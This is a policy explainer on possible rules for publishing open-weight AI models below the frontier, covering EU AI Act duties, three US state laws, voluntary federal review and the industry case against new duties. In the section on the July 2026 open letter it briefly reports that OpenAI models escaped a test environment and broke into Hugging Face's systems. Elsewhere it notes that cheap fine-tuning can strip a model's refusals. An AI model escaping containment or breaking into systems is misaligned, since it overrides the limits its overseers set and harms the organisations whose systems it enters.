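# Possible rules for publishing the weights of capable AI models below the frontier

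## What open weights are and which models fall below the frontier

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. Its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's main GPT models, keeps the weights on its own servers, and users reach the model through an app or a programming interface. Legislators have aimed most AI safety law at the few companies that build the most powerful models. Many open-weight models are somewhat less powerful or come from smaller companies, so the law largely doesn't cover them, even though they can do much of the same work. The dispute over whether it should cover them depends a good deal on how people make such models and what happens once the weights are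 public.

### How a model is made and remade

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes a model as a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, over billions or trillions of examples. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Moonshot AI offers the files for download on its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, along with the few lines of code that load them.

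Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The rule counts only the weights used to process a given token. In many large models, including Kimi's, that is a fraction of the total, so file size is a poor guide to training compute. The first and longest stage of training a leading model uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

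Giving a finished model new abilities, or weakening ones it has, costs far less than training a new model. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights. A hospital, for example, might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of X-ray images. According to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, this can take hours on a single high-end chip with techniques that adjust only a small set of numbers. Developers also use further training on a much larger scale. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from its earlier Kimi K3 by keeping the same base and adding a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Before publishing the weights, the company also deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

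In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate solutions to problems, then fine-tuned other models on them, including DeepSeek-V3. This reportedly added about $10,000 to the cost of the original training. Other researchers have distilled models with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself improve the best models. But the stronger model can be closed, since only its outputs are needed. Bengio and colleagues conclude that distillation can speed the spread of advanced abilities even when the original developer does not release its weights.

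### What publication changes

Closed developers let customers adapt some models. OpenAI, for instance, has offered fine-tuning of GPT-5 through its API, on its own servers and under its own rules. When weights are published, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or train away its refusals, and pass the altered copy on, all without going through the developer.

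Not everyone who can download the largest models can run or modify them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a document by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, point out that serving and fine-tuning such models takes substantial compute and expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Most downloads are of much smaller models. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), summarised a Hugging Face survey in which models with under a billion weights made up 83 percent of all downloads, and models with over 100 billion made up 1 percent. But once someone has fine-tuned a large model and published the result, others can download the altered version without doing that work themselves.

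Publishing a model's weights also limits the developer's ability to monitor use and fix flaws. A company that runs a closed model can watch for patterns of abuse, close an account and trace an incident back to a customer. Tse and colleagues note that after an open release, the developer can do none of these things for copies that run elsewhere. If researchers find a flaw in a closed model, the company can fix it for every user, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

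A developer can retire a closed model but cannot withdraw published weights. When Anthropic retired two Claude models from its programming interface in mid-2026, every application built on them had to switch to another model or stop working. Hugging Face can take an open model off its site, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers, but a determined person will find a copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. Developers lose control of the weights when they publish them, and some now wait before doing so. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own app and interface from 24 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral, a French company, gave the model three weeks of extra training before releasing its weights.

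The developer's remaining control is the licence, a contract that comes with the files. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models, sorts licences into permissive ones, which let people use, modify and sell the model freely, and custom ones, which add conditions. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million. Other licences forbid certain uses. Courts have not yet tested many of these terms, and a contract does little to stop a user whom nobody can identify.

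Journalists and companies often call all open-weight models "open source", which is usually wrong. A fully open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can study how it was made and try to reproduce it. Lambert's examples are OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, and Pythia, from the group EleutherAI; Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi are open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, with much of the data published but not all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source. The distinction matters less for safety than for science, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it.

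### Three ways to be capable and below the frontier

The frontier is the most capable models at a given time, and it moves with every major release. Lawmakers need a definition they can write into a statute, so they usually approximate the frontier by training compute, company size or both. A capable model can fall outside the frontier by either measure.

Most obviously, a model can fall below the frontier by trailing the leaders by some months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest current example. Others are Mistral Large 4, whose weights have been public since late October, and Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, places Kimi about three months and Ergo about six months behind the best closed models on the market. A trailing model may match the frontier in one field and fall far short of it in another. In tests that Amazon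 (2026) ran for Ergo's launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 77.9 percent of the problems in DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, while Anthropic's leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, solved 75.2 percent. On a set of scientific computing tasks, Kimi scored 35.7 percent and Fable 70.2 percent.

A model can also fall outside a law because its developer is too small. A statute that binds only companies above a certain revenue exempts a start-up that earns less, whatever its model can do. The most likely recent example is Beam, a model with 501 billion weights that the New York start-up Reflection AI released on 16 October 2026, as Marshall (2026) reported in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Its exemption is unconfirmed because it depends on Reflection's revenue and on the compute used to train Beam. Reflection is still a substantial business, and Forlini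 (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, describes its billion-dollar agreements for computing power and deals with several US government agencies. Beam also trails the frontier, scoring 42 percent on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests. Ergo trails too but comes from one of the largest companies in the world, so a rule based on company size would treat the two models very differently.

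Other models are made cheaply from a stronger one. By December 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 models on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to a Hugging Face report covered by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI*, 2026). Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that US organisations published between January and July 2026 were Chinese models that the publisher had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular chips, as 华尔街见闻 reported from Hugging Face's summer survey. Recent distilled models are harder to identify, and a developer that has trained on a competitor's closed model has little reason to disclose it.

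A rule based on training compute fits these derived models poorly, because someone who fine-tunes Qwen for an afternoon uses almost no compute, yet the result keeps most of what the model gained from Alibaba's original training. A rule that covered every derived model would apply mostly to models that hardly anyone uses. About 86 percent of the models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, and 1.5 percent account for nearly all the traffic.

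### Why people value open release, and what they disagree about

Open release has large benefits, which nearly everyone in the dispute accepts. Researchers can examine the inside of a model, keep a fixed copy and rerun an experiment years later, none of which a closed service guarantees. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, examined 21 million scientific articles. Among those from the first half of 2026 whose authors worked with a single family of language models, 44 percent used an open-weight one. Dunivin attributes much of the recent growth to the arrival of good Chinese models, not to a general turn towards open science. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep confidential records off other companies' servers. Small models can also work without an internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava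 leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone. Open weights also let other firms compete with the few that can afford to train a leading model, and their prices can be much lower. In one web design test that 凤凰网 cites, the open-weight GLM-5.2, listed at $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, listed at $50.

Laws written for frontier models do not apply to most of these releases, and some people want that changed. Bengio and colleagues observe that there are arguments both for special requirements for open-weight models and for special exemptions. One position is that developers who publish weights below the frontier should have no new duties, because their models add little to what people can already do and the duties would burden research and competition. A second is that the law should require the same safety test for open and closed models and base duties on what a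 model can do. A third is that open releases need stricter duties than closed ones, because a developer that cannot monitor, correct or withdraw its model needs a wider margin of safety before publishing it.

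## What current law asks of developers who publish weights

Whether a law covers an open-weight model depends mostly on the model's training compute, then on its licence and its developer's revenue. A hypothetical company illustrates how these conditions combine. It earns $40 million a year, mainly from building software for clients. In 2026 it trained a text model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about what the rule of thumb gives for 83 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens. It published the weights under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, and charges nothing for them.

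In the European Union, this company has to keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In the United States, the three state laws on frontier models don't apply to it, although an older California law on training data probably does. Federal review of new models is voluntary. None of these rules requires the company to test its model for dangerous abilities before release.

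### The European duties

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has issued guidelines with a rough numerical test for this. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That much compute is typical for a model with one billion weights and a large dataset, according to *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face. The example model took fifty times as much. Narrow models are not covered, whatever their size. The guidelines' examples include a model that only transcribes speech and one that only plays chess, each trained with 10^24 FLOP.

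The Act's duties fall on the "provider", meaning anyone who develops a model and puts it on the EU market, whether for payment or free and wherever they are based. Models used only for scientific research are exempt. Hobbyists' models are most likely exempt too, because putting something on the market requires commercial activity. What counts as commercial is unsettled. Under general EU guidance on product rules, the answer depends on how regularly someone supplies a product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. A related EU law on the security of digital products treats free software as non-commercial if its maker doesn't make money from it, and the guide suggests that the AI Act might work similarly. A firm with paying clients that publishes a model in the course of its business would be unwise to rely on that argument.

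Under EU law, a company that keeps its model's weights closed and sells access must draw up technical documentation for regulators and give a version to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy, publish a summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative there. Of these duties, only the copyright policy and the training-data summary apply to a company that releases the weights freely.

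The copyright policy sets out how the company complies with EU law on copyright and related rights. The Commission provides a template for the summary. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, describes several of the template's fields. The developer has to name the web domains it collected text from, identify the crawlers (the programs that collected the text) and give details of any synthetic data. The summary should appear with the model's other documentation, which for the example company would naturally be on the page where people download the weights.

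To qualify for the lighter treatment, a developer must meet three conditions. Its licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The developer must publish the weights together with information about the model's architecture and use. And it must not charge for the model or otherwise make money from it, for example by requiring users to buy technical support, view advertisements or hand over personal data. The example company's work for clients doesn't break this last condition, as long as nobody has to become a client to get the model. It is less clear how far a company may go in selling services alongside a free model.

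Many open-weight licences fail the first condition. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that limit a model to research, forbid certain uses or attach commercial terms, and the guide lists Meta's Llama 3 8B as a model that doesn't qualify. Kimi K3's licence would probably fail too, because of its commercial terms. The guidelines make an exception for specific and proportionate restrictions aimed at serious risks to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer could therefore forbid using its model to develop weapons, for example, and perhaps still keep the exemption.

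A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP falls below the Act's higher compute threshold, so the company doesn't have to follow the safety rules, including safety testing, whether or not it publishes the weights. The exemption for free release saves the company some paperwork and the cost of a representative.

### How a smaller model could come under the EU's safety rules

The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act defines as models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its cumulative training compute passes the threshold. The developer must then notify the Commission, but it can submit evidence that its model exceptionally poses no such risk.

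The open-source exemption doesn't cover systemic-risk models, so a developer that publishes one under a free licence has all the duties of a closed developer, including the documentation and the representative. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the authorities, and protect the model against theft and tampering, although this protection matters mainly before an open model is published. The EU therefore already limits its relaxed rules for open models to those below 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

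The example model's training compute is half the threshold. Because the count is cumulative, the presumption would apply to a new version if the company kept the same base and added a little more than 5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The company's revenue does not affect whether the model falls into the class.

The Commission can also add the model to the systemic-risk class without a new statute, even if the company doesn't train it further. One way is to designate the model, by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the class, whatever its training compute. The criteria, in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely people use it across the EU.

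The capability test for designation compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a model that could help with serious harm may still fall short because the leaders are further ahead. The capability case for designating a given model also weakens as the frontier advances, even if the model doesn't change. The test is harder to apply to models with uneven capabilities. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, keeps up with the leaders in software engineering but not in scientific computing, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as matching them. Wide use might be a stronger ground for designating a popular open-weight model, but downloads are a poor measure of use, and the developer can't see who is running copies elsewhere.

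The other way is to amend the thresholds, which the Commission may do to keep the Act in line with the state of the art. If it lowered the systemic-risk threshold from 10^25 to 10^24, the example company would go from two duties to the full set. The full set would also apply to every other developer of a general-purpose model in that range, open or closed. The Commission could instead raise the threshold as leading developers use more compute.

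### People who modify someone else's model

Many open-weight models start from another developer's weights. Under the Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that the modification must take more than one-third of the compute that went into the original model.

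For the example model, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. In ten hours, a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second completes 3.6 × 10^19, less than one forty-thousandth of the threshold. A hospital that adapts the model to its records therefore doesn't become a provider, and neither does someone who spends an afternoon training away its refusals. A modifier that exceeds the threshold has duties only for what it changed, such as the new training data. If it releases the result under a free licence, it gets the same exemptions as the original developer.

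Often nobody outside the original company knows how much compute it used to train the model. In that case, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models*, the modifier uses one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk. In the example, others can use up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model before they take on any duties if the company publishes its compute figure but, oddly, only a fiftieth of that if it doesn't.

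The rule also leaves a gap for systemic-risk models. Someone who downloads one and removes its safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning stays far below either version of the threshold. The original developer had to assess the model's risks, but the person who altered it has no obligations under the Act's rules for model providers, unless the authorities treat so small a change as significant despite the rule of thumb.

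### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. For a company with $40 million in revenue, 3 percent is $1.2 million, far less than the fixed sum. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The example company published its model in 2026, so it has no grace period.

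The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and one for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). That last channel could matter for open-weight models, whose users can be the first to notice that a required document is missing.

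The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026) and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). The Office also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, took the requests as a sign that the Office expects companies to have already worked out which class their models belong to.

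Developers have complied unevenly with the duty to publish a training-data summary, one of the two duties that apply to the example company. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and judged that about 20 more were missing, excluding models with the later deadline. It gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Many named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without identifying the version used, and none listed the websites the developer had crawled. The grades are the group's own, and some of the "missing" summaries may exist, since the researchers had trouble finding several that did. But they found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had recently released models. Several of the most widely used open-weight model families therefore seem to lack a document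 that even the lightest tier of the Act requires.

The Commission's attention has since turned mostly to the largest closed developers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The same issue describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who urged the EU to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute. This affects the example company too, because outsiders can count the weights in its published files but can't tell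 from them how many operations the training took.

### Three state laws with the same threshold

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models. California's was first, and the other two adopted its main definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The example model was trained with a twentieth of that many operations, so its developer is not a "frontier developer" and has no obligations under any of the three laws.

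A developer's revenue matters only after a model has crossed the compute threshold. A frontier developer of any size must publish a basic report when it releases a model, including the intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. If it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments in its release reports. If the example company trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, its small revenue would exempt it from these additional duties but not from the basic ones. Reflection AI would likewise owe at least the basic duties if Beam's training passed 10^26 operations.

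All three laws treat publishing weights as deploying a model, since "deploy" includes making it available for others to modify or copy. They neither exempt open releases nor add duties for them. The framework they require must cover the security of "unreleased" weights, which leaves a developer free to publish them.

Two details of these laws would matter for open models if the threshold were lowered. The first is the definition of catastrophic risk, which covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something other than a foundation model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion by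 showing that another open-weight model gives the same help. The second is incident reporting, which would work less well for open releases. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but a company whose model runs on other people's machines may never discover one.

Fine-tuning someone else's frontier model probably doesn't make a company a frontier developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the frontier threshold. A start-up that downloaded a model trained with 10^26 operations and spent 10^21 fine-tuning it would not naturally fit that definition. However, the compute count includes changes made to a "preceding foundation model", which could suggest that the original model's compute counts toward the fine-tuned copy's total. No court has had to decide the question.

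#### New York's dropped clause on distillation

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed on 19 December 2025, counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling a frontier model into it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). This was the only provision in the three laws aimed at models that get their ability from a stronger one.

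The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the RAISE Act's original article with one that uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and has no clause on distillation. The governor had negotiated the changes with the legislature, and Pozza, Scott and White (2026) record that the amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026 and then became law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level. They are now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

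The old clause would have covered fewer cases than it might seem. It applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and the example company is unlikely to have spent that much. Distillation can also cost far less than $5 million, as it reportedly did for DeepSeek.

Under the new text, New York's attorney general can seek these penalties only from large frontier developers. A company with $40 million in revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish its report and disclose incidents, but it wouldn't face these penalties if it failed to.

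#### Illinois and its audits

Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its duties don't start until 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The bill as passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the report.

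The audits don't apply to the example company. Like California's law, the bill mentions models below the frontier only to encourage frontier developers to report serious incidents involving those models. That encouragement doesn't extend to a company that makes only smaller models.

#### How the states could widen their laws

In the findings at the start of the law, California's legislators wrote that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that further legislation might then be necessary. They also wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They therefore deliberately set a threshold that left these models out, based on their judgment of the risks in September 2025.

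The law also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in an online archive of AI laws. The department must consult the open-source community, among others, and aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The stated purpose of the review is to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" to well-resourced companies, so the review is unlikely to extend the law to smaller models. The department also can't change the definitions itself, since its recommendations go to the legislature.

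Agencies in New York and Illinois will also suggest changes in annual reports, the first due in January 2028 and January 2029 respectively. New York's new AI office can add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, but it has no express power to change the thresholds. No agency in the three states therefore has a power like the Commission's to bring a single model under the rules or lower the compute threshold.

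#### An older California law on training data

The example company probably does have one duty in California, which is to post documentation about its training data on its website. An earlier state law requires this of anyone who makes a generative AI system or service publicly available to Californians. The California Legislature summarises that law in the digest at the head of SB 53 and mentions no minimum for compute or revenue. The company could use much of the same material for its European summary. Both duties concern where the data came from, not what the model can do.

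### The voluntary federal review

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, although members have circulated drafts. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers share models with the government before public release, so that officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity.

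The review reportedly exempts American open-weight models. It is unconfirmed whether that exemption still stands in December 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's brief description of the order doesn't mention one. The exemption makes no difference to the example company, because the framework is for frontier developers and even they can decline. It would matter more to a large American company that publishes a model close to the frontier, as Amazon did with Ergo. Without the exemption, the government would ask to see such a model before release, as it does with closed developers, and officials might find a problem while the company could still hold back the weights.

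The table shows where the example company stands under each set of rules.

| Rules | Do they apply to the example company? | What it owes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes: above 10^23 FLOP, with the open-source exemption | Copyright policy and public training-data summary |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No: below 10^25, unless the Commission designates the model or lowers the line | Nothing |
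| California SB 53 | No: below 10^26 | Nothing |
| California's earlier training-data law | Probably | Training-data documentation on its website |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No: below 10^26 | Nothing |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, from 1 January 2027 | No: below 10^26 | Nothing |
| Federal pre-release review | No: voluntary, and for frontier developers | Nothing |

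## The case for leaving these releases free of new duties

Opponents of new duties want the law to keep leaving most open-weight models below the frontier alone. They argue that these models strengthen competition and help people defend their computer systems, and that rules that slow American developers mostly benefit Chinese ones. When someone uses a model to do harm, they want the law to deal first with that person or with the company that built the product. The best-known statement on their side is an open letter from July 2026, although some signatories would accept more regulation than this.

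### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to the national security law forum Just Security, it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Four days after the release, *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to restrict Chinese open models and had tried before. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off US access to their models without a licence. The White House had considered letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped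 these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

Twenty-five companies and organisations responded on 24 July by signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original signatories include Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Reflection AI, the developer of Beam. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of the model and altered copies are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. They also expect open models to eventually have better safeguards, since many outside researchers can examine a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and work on fixes. They also say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates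 single points of failure.

The rest of the letter is mostly about competition. With open weights, a start-up or university can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task, and a customer can change suppliers without losing what it has built. The signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask officials not to treat all distillation as theft.

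Two incidents from 2026 support parts of this case. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. Interconnects AI, Lambert's newsletter, points out that outsiders gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos during a very limited private test. The first incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from having open models, but weaker evidence about new duties, since Hugging Face could presumably have used a safety-tested model just as well. Anthropic disputes the general claim, arguing that broad access may help attackers at least as much as defenders.

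By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, according to the later list on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Amazon had joined, but Anthropic had not. Many signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Axios notes that Nvidia gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Many of the others build products on open models or rent out the machines that run them.

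The signatories praise rigorous evaluation without saying whether the law should require it, so the long list of names doesn't show that the industry opposes safety testing. OpenAI had endorsed a frontier safety bill in Massachusetts days before the letter appeared, and its spokesperson called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. The letter's request for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" conflicts most with new duties, because testing before release is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

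The White House backed off its planned curbs for now after industry protests, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

### Duties that only large companies can afford

A safety test costs roughly the same for every developer, so it is a larger burden for small ones. The software company discussed earlier, with $40 million in revenue, used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train its model. That would have cost about $4 million on chips that perform 10^15 operations a second and rent for $3 an hour. If an outside test for dangerous abilities cost $1 million per model, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add a quarter to the company's training cost. It would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a frontier model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Someone who distilled a model for $10,000 would pay a hundred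 times as much for the test as for the model.

Recurring duties widen the cost gap between open and closed developers. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that Anthropic endorsed a version of the Massachusetts bill that required independent testing for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and civil penalties. If a legislature extended this duty to smaller open releases, a company that earns nothing directly from its model would have to pay for testing twice a year. A closed developer can end its costs by retiring an old model, but an open developer can't withdraw published weights, so its duty might never end unless the law set a limit.

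Some opponents of new duties suspect that the large closed companies want the government to suppress open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source close to the administration told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies came to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban. Masnick (2026), who runs the technology policy site Techdirt, finds the denial unpersuasive. His article *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good.

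Closed developers would clearly gain from rules that reduced the supply of cheap open models. That is a reason to read their proposals carefully, but it doesn't settle whether a particular test is worth its cost. The same suspicion applies to Nvidia and the investors who signed the letter. The charge of self-interest also doesn't fit the laws already in force very well, because California, New York and Illinois reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic and OpenAI are among the companies most affected.

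A law can spare small developers without exempting every open release, which is the better reply to the cost argument. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, describes industry proposals that would test the most capable models, open or closed, and fully exempt less capable models built by start-ups and universities. Governments can also do some of the testing. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3's hacking abilities on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They found the model significantly weaker than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

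The remaining case is a medium-sized developer whose model is good enough to need a test. A $1 million test would be a minor expense for Reflection AI, which has billion-dollar agreements for computing power, but the expense might determine whether the example company publishes its next model. The cost argument is therefore strong against a duty that covers every model above a low level of compute, and much weaker against one that covers only a few unusually capable models.

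### Rules for whoever controls the use

In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on his site dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, argues that each party involved in an open release should have duties for the decisions it controls. The developer decides how to train and test the model and whether to publish it. A site that hosts the files, such as Hugging Face, decides what to check and display about them. A company that builds the model into a product decides what data and tools the model can access, which actions need a person's approval and what the system records. The user decides whether to misuse the model.

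Buytaert's own project, Drupal, works this way. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, not the people who wrote the software. The project does control how it handles security flaws, so its security team keeps a reported flaw private while it prepares a fix, then tells site owners to upgrade. Buytaert would model government rules on road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet safety standards, drivers have to pass a test, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He once favoured something like the approval process for new drugs but now thinks it a poor fit, because a regulator approves a drug for particular uses and people use a general model for almost anything.

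Buytaert treats blocking a release as an exceptional step. Before taking it, he thinks, a government should have clear evidence that the answer to two questions is yes:

1. Would the release make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already get?
2. Would blocking it meaningfully reduce the danger, instead of moving access to another country or another way of distributing the files?

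He defines catastrophic harm as mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he believed one eventually would.

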